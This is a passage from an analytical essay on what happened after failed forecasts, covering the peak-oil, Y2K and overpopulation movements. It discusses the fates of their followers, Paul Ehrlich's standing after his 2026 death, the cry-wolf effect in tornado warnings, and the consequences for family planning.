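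Herring thinks the main causes lay within the society. Most members were in their forties and fifties, the leaders disliked street protest, and Davoll preferred analysing problems to campaigning. Friends of the Earth, a livelier environmental group founded in Britain in 1970, grew from 1,000 supporters in 1971 to 5,000 in 1976 and 16,000 by 1979, despite the same economy and the same lack of interest from newspapers. Its growth is good evidence that the recession was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence against Davoll's point about the birth rate, because Friends of the Earth campaigned on returnable bottles and whales and had never staked its reputation on British overpopulation.

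Melton's reasoning suggested that an organisation with other purposes would fall back on them when its forecast failed. ZPG did so. The Conservation Society tried to by setting up working parties on transport, energy and farming, but Davoll found that these made it hard to explain to newcomers what the society was for. Other groups already campaigned on these subjects, and did it better. A second purpose seems to save an organisation only if no other group pursues it equally well.

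The society's collapse did its members little harm. It never had more than two or three paid staff, and middle-aged members with settled jobs lost only their subscriptions and spare time. Ian Breach, its unpaid press officer until 1972, became a freelance journalist and wrote about nuclear energy for *The Guardian* and *New Scientist*. Davoll had the most at stake. In 1990 he admitted that he had been convinced only profound social change would work, but had been "at a loss" to suggest action with visible results.

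### The peakists

Peakists seem to have given up more. Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*, estimated that over 200,000 Americans became peakists between 2005 and 2010. He ran two surveys, with 1,000 and 600 respondents, spent three years observing the movement, and reported that many participants changed occupation, bought land or even left their partners.

According to Kaminski's review for Resilience, nearly 75% of respondents had stockpiled goods, 53% drove less, 32% had bought a more economical car and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11% had done nothing. Between 75% and 80% of respondents were men, and about 90% were white.

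Schneider-Mayerson found his respondents through two blogs, so his survey almost certainly makes the movement look more committed than it was. One blog was by James Howard Kunstler, whose bestseller *The Long Emergency* (2005) describes life after cheap oil, and the other was by Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who counselled people distressed about peak oil. People who regularly read such blogs and answer a long survey have probably done more than people who were convinced by a documentary.

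If one in five of all 200,000 believers changed occupation, 40,000 people did so. But if the blogs' readers made up only a tenth of the believers, and nobody else changed occupation, the number would be 4,000, or 2% of the movement. Some of these people would have changed jobs anyway, particularly during the recession that began in late 2007, and may afterwards have described the move as preparation.

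Much of the preparation kept its value. Fuel-efficient cars were a good purchase while oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and gold bought in 2005 had more than tripled in price by 2011. But people who bet on oil itself in the summer of 2008 did badly. Peakists who retrained as electricians had a useful trade whatever happened to oil, while taking up subsistence farming made sense only if the collapse came.

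The social harm was harder to undo. Respondents told Schneider-Mayerson that others called them "kooks" and "crackpots", and many stopped mentioning their views to family, friends or colleagues. Most knew other peakists only online, which made the movement lonely but also easy to leave, since a person could stop believing without telling anyone.

The organisations declined quickly. Greer writes in Resilience that ASPO-USA, the American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas, opened a lobbying office in Washington with a paid director before it had secured the money to keep it going. Its leaders expected governments would soon have to take the subject seriously, and members of Congress attended its conferences in the capital. Its last conference seems to have been in Austin, Texas, in late 2012, and in December 2016 Greer called the organisation "apparently moribund".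 Another annual conference, in Pennsylvania, lasted three years. The Oil Drum, the movement's most respected website, started in 2005 and stopped publishing new articles in 2013, when its editors were short of contributors.

Schneider-Mayerson dates the end of the peak oil movement to 2011, three years before the oil price crashed. Peakists therefore began to leave even though one part of their forecast, expensive oil, was coming true. But the collapse they predicted had not happened, and people went on driving to work with oil at more than $100 a barrel. It must have been hard to stay alarmed for years.

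Greer argues that failed predictions alone do not end a movement, since economists and pundits survive many of them. He thinks peakists were so sure events would prove them right that they neglected to recruit the public or build up their own funds, which fits what happened to ASPO-USA. But organisations with a long-term plan can also decline, as the Conservation Society did, so better planning may only have delayed the end.

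Some peakists kept their beliefs for years. Kaminski, reviewing the book in 2017, still thought decline was unavoidable, and Greer suggested reviving the cause under a new name. The surveys, though, describe people while they were still in the movement. Nobody seems to have followed up to ask whether those who changed occupation kept their new work or regretted the change.

### Programmers and preparers after Y2K

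Most people who worked on Y2K were doing a job with a known end date. If many had lost their jobs when it ended, employment should have dipped in 2000. Computer systems design and related services, the US industry that includes most IT contractors, had about 1.25 million jobs in 2000 and about 1.3 million in 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number then fell to about 1.1 million in 2003.

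The dot-com boom and crash make these figures hard to interpret. Internet companies were still hiring in early 2000, and may have hidden a fall in Y2K work by taking on people who had finished it. The losses after 2001 coincided with a recession and the collapse of hundreds of technology firms, so they can't be attributed to the end of Y2K work. The totals also don't show differences between people. A young contractor could move to web programming more easily than a 58-year-old who had come out of retirement to repair COBOL, the old business language used in many of the faulty programs.

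The kind of work changed as well. The bureau counted about 530,000 computer programmers in 2000 and only about 390,000 in 2005, while the number of software engineers rose from about 640,000 to about 780,000. The two groups together stayed almost the same size. Some of the change was probably just in job titles, and some came from companies sending routine programming abroad.

Many of the firms that took on the work adapted well. Indian software companies had won American customers by supplying programmers for date repairs, and they used those contacts to sell other services. According to their trade association, India's software exports rose from about $4 billion in the year to March 2000 to more than $6 billion the next year. Some of the old skills were still useful in April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's ageing computers and the governor appealed for volunteers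 who knew COBOL.

These people could move on because banks and governments needed working software whether or not the alarm was justified. Their employers had also paid for the preparations, so programmers who thought the danger was exaggerated earned the same wage as those who filled their baths on New Year's Eve in case the water supply failed.

People who expected Y2K to bring about the collapse of society paid for their own generators, dried food and sometimes a house in the country. Those whose later lives are easy to trace are authors who already had a way to earn a living. Ed Yourdon, a software consultant who co-wrote *Time Bomb 2000*, continued to write about software until shortly before his death in 2016. Gary North, who ran a website forecasting collapse, sold economics newsletters for years before Y2K and for two decades afterwards. Ordinary households left far less of a record,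 so it is unclear how many moved or how much they lost.

The preparers did have one advantage over peakists, which was a forecast with a firm date. They learned within days that they had been wrong, so they could stop spending and go back to work. A peakist who expected a collapse by 2025 could have kept preparing for twenty years.

### Do believers hold on harder when a prophecy fails?

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter claimed in *When Prophecy Fails* that, under five conditions, people respond to a failed prediction by believing more strongly. If they were right, the members who had given up most would be the least able to move on.

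- The person holds the belief with deep conviction.
- The person has acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
- The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
- Undeniable evidence does refute it.
- The person has the support of other believers.

Festinger called the mechanism cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A man who lost his job over his belief in a flood that never came cannot get the job back by changing his mind. He can reduce the discomfort by finding a reason why he was right all along, and reduce it further by persuading other people to agree.

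Dorothy Martin's followers appeared to become more eager for publicity after their prophecy failed. They turned reporters away before 21 December 1954, then telephoned the newspapers themselves when the flood did not come. Charles Laughead told Riecken that night, "I've cut every bridge," and said that he could not afford to doubt.

In a paper published on 4 November 2025, Kelly found two serious problems with the book's account. One is that the group had been recruiting all along. Laughead's letters about the prophecy appeared in a UFO magazine that autumn, and the group planned a book. In early December two members spent more than an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, but the psychologists treated this as a period of little recruiting. Yet they counted Martin's hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as a sign of new zeal.

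The observers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers believed Riecken had great spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He told Laughead that he had doubts and asked for help, which prompted Laughead's speech about cutting every bridge. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote her message that God had called off the flood. One paid observer also invented psychic messages for another member. The investigators and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

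The believers seem mostly to have dropped the prophecy afterwards, without defending it or openly admitting it was wrong. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected flying saucers to pick anyone up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly calls Martin's remark a recantation, though she was also rewriting what she had believed. He found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. They stopped mentioning the prophecy, even in articles for readers who would have sympathised. Martin later taught new followers under another name, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled contain no defence or description of the prophecy.

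Silence is weaker evidence of lost belief than an admission, because people can privately keep believing something that embarrasses them in public. But the 1956 book predicted that the members would spread the belief, and they did not.

Studies of other groups also count against the idea that recruiting rises after a failed prediction. Joseph Zygmunt and Richard Singelenberg, in separate studies, found that failed dates reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Robert Balch and colleagues found that a Baha'i sect in the United States lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after a predicted disaster failed to occur. Kelly also cites a 1962 study by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden of a Pentecostal group that had gone into shelters to await a nuclear war. He reads it as a failure of both faith and recruiting, which goes too far. Hardyck and Braden reported that the group made no effort to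 win converts, but that most members came out with their faith intact.

Some committed believers keep their beliefs after a prediction fails, but there is little reason to expect the failure to make them recruit harder. There is also some doubt about the broader theory of cognitive dissonance. In a standard test of it, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion, then check whether those who felt free to refuse change their minds more than those who did not. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the evidence, notes that a large replication across many laboratories in 2024 found no such effect. Gulyas, the historian of UFO beliefs, thinks the faults of the 1956 study damage the theory less than Kelly supposes.

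A group can also seem to grow more fervent even when none of its members does. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described this as the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs. His essay took its example from *When Prophecy Fails*, but the arithmetic works without it. By the psychologists' count, 33 people attended the group's meetings in East Lansing. Eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and 18 were hardly members. Suppose these three sets of people were 90%, 50% and 10% confident in the prophecy, which gives an average of about 38%. If the failure halves everyone's confidence and only the eight heavily committed members stay, the group's average rises to 45%, although each of them has fallen from 90%.

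This describes the population groups better than dissonance theory does. Most people who joined in the rush of 1971 left when their subscriptions ran out, without having to decide whether Ehrlich was right. The members who stayed in ZPG were probably more committed on average than the members of 1971, even if none of them had become more certain.

The theory is most likely to hold for people who gave the most, and the leaders did keep their beliefs. The Ehrlichs stood by their message for decades, and Davoll never gave up his view that endless growth was the root of environmental damage. But people with the firmest beliefs are also the most likely to found an organisation or take a job in one, so their careers may not have caused their persistence. To find out, someone would have to compare people who were equally convinced when they applied for jobs in the movement, some of whom were hired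 and some turned down.

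## What became of the credibility of those who warned

Ehrlich won most of his scientific prizes after the famines he predicted had failed to arrive, and in the same years newspaper columnists made fun of him. Credibility covers at least three things here. One is a person's standing among the specialists who award prizes and decide which papers to publish. Another is the person's standing with the public, who mostly know specialists from newspapers and television. The third is how seriously people take warnings about a subject, such as population, oil or software, whoever gives them. Different people judge these things on different evidence, so one can rise while another falls.

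### Ehrlich's standing among scientists

Ehrlich first became known for his research on butterflies. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Paul Ehrlich ForMemRS*, he and Peter Raven coined the term coevolution for the way two closely linked species, such as a plant and the insect that eats it, adapt to each other. His predictions of famine had no bearing on whether that work was correct.

In 1990, the year he lost his bet with Simon, Paul Ehrlich won a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields the Nobel Prizes don't cover. The Royal Society elected him a foreign member in 2012, and the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* credits him with "nearly every major environmental prize".

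The MacArthur Foundation honoured Paul Ehrlich for his warnings about overpopulation as well as for his biology. Its page *About Paul's Work* praises his butterfly research, but opens by calling him "a pioneer in alerting the public to the problems of overpopulation". The page also lists a book he published in 2000, so the foundation still counted the warnings in his favour a decade after the famines he predicted should have come.

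Journals also kept publishing him. His publication list at Stanford University includes papers on mass extinction from 2022 and 2023, in journals of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences. *The Cruelty Is the Point*, a hostile essay in Breakthrough Journal, notes that in the week he died a journal published a paper he co-wrote arguing that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people.

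Ehrlich never retracted the forecast. *The professor who hated babies* (Haspel, 2026) recalls that in 2015 he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he were writing then. In 2023 he admitted to some mistakes "but no basic ones", as quoted in Breakthrough Journal. He plainly kept his standing among ecologists anyway, most of whom shared his wider worry about what people were doing to nature. Economists were much harsher, but they had no say in ecology prizes, and Haspel thinks that academic criticism of Ehrlich rarely reached the public.

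### The obituaries of 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) called him a giant in his field, and the Overpopulation Project's *Goodbye Paul Ehrlich* called him a giant of the environmental movement. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), in *Nature*, ranked him among the most influential scientists of the century, but said his overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies.

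Writers outside science were often much less kind. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) called him a false prophet and a crank. That newspaper is conservative, but Haspel, a liberal who worries about low birth rates, also called Ehrlich "catastrophically wrong". The general public's views might differ from those of obituary writers, and many people under fifty may never have heard of him.

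Even Population Connection, which Paul Ehrlich co-founded, was embarrassed by him. Its article *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* (Nater, 2026) calls him "the boy who cried wolf" and says that his exaggerated predictions came to define his legacy. Nater also says that his openness to coercion deserves criticism and that, as far as the organisation knows, he never publicly renounced it. But she thinks his warnings about pandemics, environmental damage and nuclear war were largely right. Some older members did not share her doubts about him. In Population Connection's *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026), a former activist in ZPG's Monterey Bay chapter recalled a packed bookshop talk in 1996 and wrote that technology had only delayed the disaster.

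The argument started again in November, after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute to Ehrlich on the 18th, one of a series on prominent researchers. When the journal promoted the tribute online nine days later, it called him "a pioneering naturalist, biologist, and public intellectual". The conservative site Townhall quoted the description with disgust in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026).

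Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, published in the magazine The Argument, made a more careful complaint. The tribute called Ehrlich a "visionary" but gave *The Population Bomb* only one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas thought that a journal that praises a man's vision must explain that vision, including his support for compulsory sterilisation in India. She compared the tribute with earlier ones in the series, to Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman. Physicists confirmed Hawking's 1971 prediction about merging black holes in 2025, and most of Kahneman's classic experiments on risk have held up when repeated. Ehrlich's best-known predictions had failed when checked, which the journal barely mentioned.

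Demsas seems right on this point, though PNAS can be partly defended. Hawking and Kahneman made their claims in scientific journals, whereas Ehrlich made his in a paperback, so a scientific journal might reasonably focus on his butterfly research. But PNAS had also praised him as a public intellectual, which he was because of the paperback.

The standing of overpopulation as a subject is harder to judge. In an obituary published by Down To Earth, Bill Kovarik, a professor of communication, recalls that the first UN environment conference, held in Stockholm in 1972, put population growth near the top of the world's agenda. Moss (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* that countries such as Singapore, South Korea and China are now trying to raise their birth rates. Ehrlich's damaged reputation probably had little to do with that, since a government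 with a shrinking workforce would worry about births even if nobody had written *The Population Bomb*.

Haspel and Nater disagree about which side won the argument over population. Haspel believes that most American liberals still think fewer people would be better, and that this makes low birth rates almost impossible to discuss. Nater believes that enthusiasts for growth have won over mainstream opinion, and that they treat the failure of the predicted famines to occur as proof that the planet has no limits. Each feels outnumbered, so both may be exaggerating the other side's strength.

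### Y2K as a byword for panic

Peter de Jager predicted in 1993 that the date fault would damage the computer industry's credibility. The industry did lose credibility, but for a different reason than he expected. According to Gordon Smith's *Y2K: crisis averted or con?*, an Irish Times article written ten years after the date change, hardly anyone blamed programmers for creating the fault, but people felt programmers had fooled them. Smith remembers the tone of news reports soon turning to annoyance, and says Y2K became shorthand for a worldwide panic over nothing.

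The best figure comes from a survey by the publisher CMP Media, cited by Quiggin, in which 63% of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers thought Y2K had been mostly hype. If the sample was random, the margin of error is only two or three points. The bigger problem is that the figure combines two groups. If each made up half the sample, 63% of both groups could have thought so, or 46% of professionals and 80% of consumers. Only the second result would show that programmers kept more respect among colleagues than among customers.

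Quiggin also looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 used it as an example of an unfounded scare or referred to the boom in equipment sales and the slump that followed. Fewer described the preparations as useful practice for real emergencies such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Quiggin takes this as a sign that most people had come to see the fears as overblown. He is probably right, but a journalist can mention a boom in computer sales without thinking the danger was imaginary, so the count somewhat overstates the evidence for his view.

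Specialists Smith interviewed were kinder to the effort. A risk management expert called it a good example of dealing with a danger in time. The technology writer Robert X. Cringely guessed that about half the money was wasted and that there was a lot of fraud, but he still thought the work had to be done. De Jager insisted that firms paid because they had tested their systems with the year 00 and watched them stop. People who had seen those tests had a reason to trust him that newspaper readers lacked.

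### The sceptics who were right

The people who had doubted the Y2K alarm gained very little credibility afterwards. Quiggin recalls that only three people regularly expressed doubts in the Australian press: himself, the columnist Stewart Fist and Graeme Bond, a computer analyst who was running a large Y2K programme. Others in the debate called such people Pollyannas, and almost nobody took notice of them. When the public later came to a similar view, there was no official inquiry into who had been right, since nearly every organisation had gone along with the spending.

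Simon fared a little better, since the bet made him a hero to free-market economists. But no foundation gave him a prize like Ehrlich's. He joked in 1997 that he couldn't even get a McDonald's, never mind a MacArthur. People rarely remember when a sceptic was right, because the sceptic predicted that nothing much would happen.

The peakists show that credibility with the public can also be low before a forecast fails. Schneider-Mayerson's respondents described being ridiculed while they were still active, years before their predicted dates for collapse. The mockery was therefore not a judgment of the evidence, and peakists could fairly have discounted it, but it also meant they had little credibility to lose. When conventional crude peaked at about the time Campbell and Laherrère had predicted, few people outside the industry gave them credit. Within the movement, reputations lasted. A tribute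 on Resilience to Richard Heinberg, who wrote fourteen books, mostly about energy and the environment, says he published his newsletter for 400 months in a row.

### The false-alarm effect

A more general worry is that one failed warning makes people ignore the next, which researchers call the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. They have studied it most closely for tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and about three-quarters are false.

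Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that, with other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

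Two disasters in 2011 seemed to bear this out, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Almost 80% of warnings around Birmingham, Alabama, had been false alarms, and James Spann, a local forecaster, had no doubt that they had killed people. The National Weather Service came to a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri.

Surveys give a less clear picture. *Cry Wolf Effect?* surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were no less likely to say they would take shelter. It concluded that fears of a complacent public were probably overblown. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did predict how people responded to warnings, although it did not predict the ratio residents believed their county had, and people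 disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm.

It is hard to see how people could react to a rate they cannot report, as the last two findings suggest. Perhaps they learn from experience without keeping count. Or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way, such as having more storms at night, which would also affect the casualty figures if the statistics did not fully account for it.

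An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, repeatedly gave participants an overnight temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Each time, participants chose between salting a town's roads and risking a large penalty if the roads froze. Some groups received more false alarms than others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the researchers found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Small changes in the rate of false alarms made no significant difference. The stakes were small and the setting was a laboratory, but the result points in the same direction as the casualty records.

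### From repeated alarms to one long forecast

None of these studies involved a one-time forecast of events years ahead. Someone who has lived through dozens of tornado warnings knows roughly how often they come true and that tornadoes do happen, whereas most people who read Ehrlich had one forecast to judge him by.

Suppose a listener knows nothing about a forecaster and thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The listener's best guess is then 50%, and one failed forecast should lower it to 33%. Someone who has heard 100 tornado warnings, 75 of them false, should put the success rate at about 25%, and another false alarm should lower that estimate by only a quarter of a percentage point. So a single failed long-range forecast should damage credibility more than another false tornado warning, but only if the listener remembers the failure and later hears from the same forecaster.

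Often neither condition holds. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported in December 2022 that time was running out to save nature from mass extinction, and interviewed Ehrlich as an expert. "Humanity is not sustainable," he told the reporter. A 30-year-old viewer would have been born after the last famine Ehrlich had predicted was due.

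The difficulty of acting on a warning also matters. If a warning has a 25% chance of being right, sheltering in the basement makes sense when the possible harm is more than four times the trouble of going there. At 20%, the harm must be more than five times the trouble. That difference should change hardly anyone's decision when their life is at risk, so residents who stop sheltering have probably lost trust rather than made this calculation. Changing careers is a much greater sacrifice, so a modest fall in the odds can reasonably change that decision. Some people who ignore a second long-range warning may therefore be making a sensible adjustment that would be a dangerous mistake by the standards of the tornado studies.

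A similar computer fault due in 2038 will be a better test of whether Y2K's reputation makes people dismiss later warnings. Many older systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970, in a format that runs out of room on 19 January 2038. The fault is as real as Y2K, and its date is just as firm. If organisations put off repairs because they remember Y2K as a hoax, the false-alarm effect will have lasted almost four decades. If they make the repairs as routine maintenance, the public's memory of Y2K will have mattered little.

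### Hedges, dates and corrections

In the road-salting experiment, people made better decisions and followed the advice more often when the forecast included a probability. This makes sense, because a forecast of a 30% chance of ice is not wrong just because the roads stay dry.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence that careful claims protect credibility is mixed. Hubbert gave two possible dates for the US peak and became famous when the later one proved right. Borlaug shared Ehrlich's fears but claimed only that his wheat had gained some time, and nobody mocks him for it. Having bred the wheat surely helped his reputation too. American officials worded their Y2K warnings carefully, but this made no visible difference to public opinion, and people soon lumped the warnings together with the predictions of collapse.

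Hedging a prediction after the fact seems to help credibility least. Nater calls the famines in *The Population Bomb* "scenarios", but most people know the book for its flat statement that the battle to feed humanity was over.

A precise date makes a failure easy to prove, and Demsas gives Ehrlich some credit for being specific enough to be wrong. The physicist Heinz von Foerster gave the most precise date of all, and it did him no harm. In 1960 he and two students predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a formula in which each doubling of the population takes less time than the one before. It gives about 7 billion people for 2000, not far above the actual 6.1 billion, but about 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

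MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes how newspapers around the world covered von Foerster's paper, and how readers could not decide whether it was a warning, a satire or a mathematical game. Von Foerster defended it with a straight face and never wrote about population again. Much of the biographical work on him doesn't mention the paper. He died in 2002, and when the predicted day came, The Disinformation Chronicle's *The Apocalypse Has Arrived, and This Time It's Peer-Reviewed* (2026) used the paper to attack *Science*, which had published it. The article also argued that the journal's 2022 papers on the origin of Covid deserved no more trust. The author of a 66-year forecast will probably be dead when it fails, leaving the publisher to answer for it.

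Public correction is the hardest of these protections to assess, because hardly anyone prominent tried it. Quiggin noticed that many who had predicted the end of the world in 2000 disappeared from view, and that few other commentators changed their position. Deffeyes only moved his date for peak oil. Greer publicly admitted the peakists' error, but he had warned of it for years and so had less to take back.

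An early correction might not have restored trust quickly. Joslyn and LeClerc found in an earlier experiment that people continued to distrust a forecast after it became more accurate. But we can learn little from Ehrlich's case about whether a retraction would have helped or hurt him. The frankest admission from his own side came from Population Connection two weeks after his death, more than thirty years after the last date in his forecast had passed.

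## What became of allied causes

Most family planners, conservationists and software engineers had not staked anything on a forecast, but they shared money, staff or a public image with people who had. A failed forecast can affect an allied cause in four ways.

- Shared blame: people hold the allied cause responsible for the failed forecast, or for harm that others did because of it.
- Loss: the staked movement takes volunteers and money that the allied cause would otherwise have had.
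- Inheritance: the allied cause takes over the movement's people, skills and organisations, and may end up stronger.
- Capture: people with a different agenda use the alliance to take control of the allied cause or its good name.

The same alliance can help a cause and later hurt it. Family planning received a great deal of money because of the alarm about overpopulation, but its association with that alarm later harmed it.

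### Family planning and the population campaigners

Margaret Sanger in the United States and Marie Stopes in Britain campaigned for birth control long before the population alarm, and groups from several countries formed the International Planned Parenthood Federation in 1952. Most of their members wanted women to decide for themselves when to have children. Sinding (2016), in *Reflections on the Changing Nature of the Population Movement*, recalls how population campaigners such as John D. Rockefeller 3rd courted these groups. Many in the federation wanted to refuse the campaigners' money because people in developing countries associated population control with colonialism, but the sums became too large to turn down. Sinding ran the US government's population aid programme in the 1980s and later headed the federation, so he knew both sides, though he had spent his career on the alliance.

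The allies could agree to supply contraceptives while disagreeing about why. A women's health adviser and a population officer would both offer the pill to a woman with four children who wanted no more. If she wanted a fifth, the adviser would help her have it safely, while an officer with a quota to meet would try to talk her out of it.

Family planning benefited from its alliance with the population movement for about 25 years. Sinding cites surveys of the developing regions showing that contraceptive use among women of childbearing age rose from fewer than one in ten in the mid-1960s to almost six in ten thirty years later. A contributor to a debate in Climate & Capitalism's *Women's Rights, Population and Climate Change* (2010) credits panic about the "population bomb" with helping to launch the international family planning movement. Many women would have started using contraception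 anyway, since the pill and modern coils became available around 1960 and families were shrinking for other reasons. But the alarm clearly increased funding for family planning.

*Feminists and neo-Malthusians* (Hodgson and Watkins, 1997) describes the strains in the alliance between the two movements. Neo-Malthusians see population growth as a major cause of poverty and want lower birth rates. They planned the 1974 UN population conference in Bucharest so that governments would adopt their programme. Leaders of poorer countries replied that "development is the best contraceptive" and asked for economic aid. The conference did support family planning, but as a right of couples to decide how many children to have. Neo-Malthusians accepted this wording because it answered the charge of colonialism. It also meant that critics could hold them to it when India and China began to use force to limit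 births.

Funding also became harder to find. The Rockefeller and Ford Foundations, two of the movement's main private backers, cut their population grants significantly in the following decade. Hodgson and Watkins describe a general loss of urgency, to which the coercion, the Green Revolution and falling birth rates contributed. A 1986 report for the US National Academy of Sciences weakened the economic case for population programmes. Then the Cold War ended, and with it the fear that crowded countries would turn communist. The absence of the predicted famines was therefore only one of several reasons donors lost interest.

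### The Cairo conference

Before the UN population conference in Cairo in September 1994, Sinding tried to keep the allies together. In 1992 he argued that governments could drop their targets and instead meet the "unmet need" for contraception, meaning the need among women who wanted to delay or stop having children but were not using it. Suppose 30% of a country's couples use contraception, the government's target is 40%, and another 20% want to avoid pregnancy but have no supplies. Supplying those couples would raise use to 50% without pressuring anyone. Sinding calculated that this approach would have given most countries lower birth rates than their targets required.

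Women's health campaigners wanted more than this. The most influential group, the International Women's Health Coalition in New York, was formed in 1980 with a grant from the Population Crisis Committee, a neo-Malthusian organisation. The coalition circulated a statement that more than 2,200 people signed. In January 1994 it brought over 200 activists to Rio de Janeiro to agree on a common position, although a significant number of them thought any population policy was coercive.

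Governments at Cairo adopted most of what the campaigners wanted. Their Programme of Action never uses the phrase "population problem". It rules out coercion, rewards and penalties in family planning, and says governments should not impose demographic targets or quotas on family planning providers. One paragraph still describes slower population growth as helpful because it gives countries more time to adjust. Feminists accepted a stable population as an eventual goal, and neo-Malthusians accepted that improving women's lives was the way to reach it.

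Sinding remembers the demographic side as isolated and demoralised, whereas Hodgson and Watkins saw a new alliance on feminist terms. They doubted that it would last, because the partners still wanted different things. They also thought its factual basis was weak, because demographers knew of many places where birth rates had fallen without much progress towards equality for women.

Sinding thinks the reformers unintentionally harmed the women they meant to help, and the fall in family planning budgets after Cairo supports his view. UN figures show that donors' spending on family planning fell from about $720 million in 1995 to about $340 million in 2007. In 2000 the UN left family planning out of its Millennium Development Goals, the main list of aims for poor countries. Support began to recover around the time of a 2012 summit in London. But Sinding had feared this harm since the early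 1990s, and AIDS fits the timing equally well. It was killing millions of people, and donors would have moved money to it whatever delegates had agreed in Cairo.

Family planning did share the blame, but in both accounts its critics objected mainly to forced sterilisation, quotas and disrespect for women. Few people seem to have criticised it because the famines Ehrlich predicted never came.

### ZPG's new name

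ZPG's own reasons for becoming Population Connection in 2002 support this reading. Starkey, who works there, attributes the change to trouble the old name began to cause after Cairo, and doesn't mention the failed forecast. People hearing the name for the first time associated it with demographic targets, and some thought the group wanted zero people. School administrators hesitated to host its teaching programme, journalists called less often, and meetings with members of Congress became harder to arrange. The organisation used focus groups of its members to choose the new name.

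Starkey also writes that the mission never changed, which is doubtful. *Forsaking Fundamentals* (Beck and Kolankiewicz, 2001) reports that Zero Population Growth's board voted on 25 October 1997 to replace "stopping" population growth with "slowing" it in the group's goals. Joyce Tarnow, a former board member, resigned her 27-year membership that year. Starkey's claim holds if it refers only to the change of name in 2002, or if the organisation later returned to its original aim, which she says it still pursues.

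### Why American environmentalists stopped talking about population

In 1969 the Sierra Club, a leading conservation group, urged Americans to reach a stable population by 1990. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who founded Earth Day, later recalled that population growth had been central to the first one in 1970. His recollection appears in an extract published by NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration. By the late 1990s the subject had nearly disappeared. Michael Maher, a professor in Louisiana, randomly sampled 150 news stories about urban sprawl, endangered species and water shortages, and found that only about one in ten mentioned population growth as a cause. Only one suggested stabilising the population as part of the answer.

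The fullest explanation of the change comes from two writers with a stake in the issue. Roy Beck directed NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration, and Leon Kolankiewicz had been vice-president of a group that wanted a smaller population. Their publisher, the Center for Immigration Studies, also favours lower immigration. An earlier version, *The Environmental Movement's Retreat from Advocating U.S. Population Stabilization (1970–1998)* (2000), appeared in a scholarly journal, and readers can check several of the facts against Hodgson and Watkins, who have no such stake.

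Falling fertility is the simplest explanation for why activists left the population movement. After American fertility fell below replacement level in 1972, broadcasters wrongly announced that the country had reached zero growth. The large baby-boom generation was only starting to have children, and the population grew by 46 million between 1970 and 1990, compared with 52 million in the previous twenty years. But many activists thought they had won and moved to feminism or other environmental work. A call for fewer births would also now have seemed to single out minorities, because white women's fertility was below replacement while that of black and Latino women was still above it.

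Abortion made population a risky subject for groups that wanted support from Catholics. In 1972 a presidential commission chaired by Rockefeller recommended a stable population, along with legal abortion and contraception for minors. Catholic leaders objected, and President Nixon, who was seeking re-election, disowned the report. The Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, which legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, provoked a much larger opposition movement. Much of the evidence that this silenced environmentalists comes from the recollections of frustrated politicians and activists. ZPG, however, lobbied alongside feminists to keep abortion legal.

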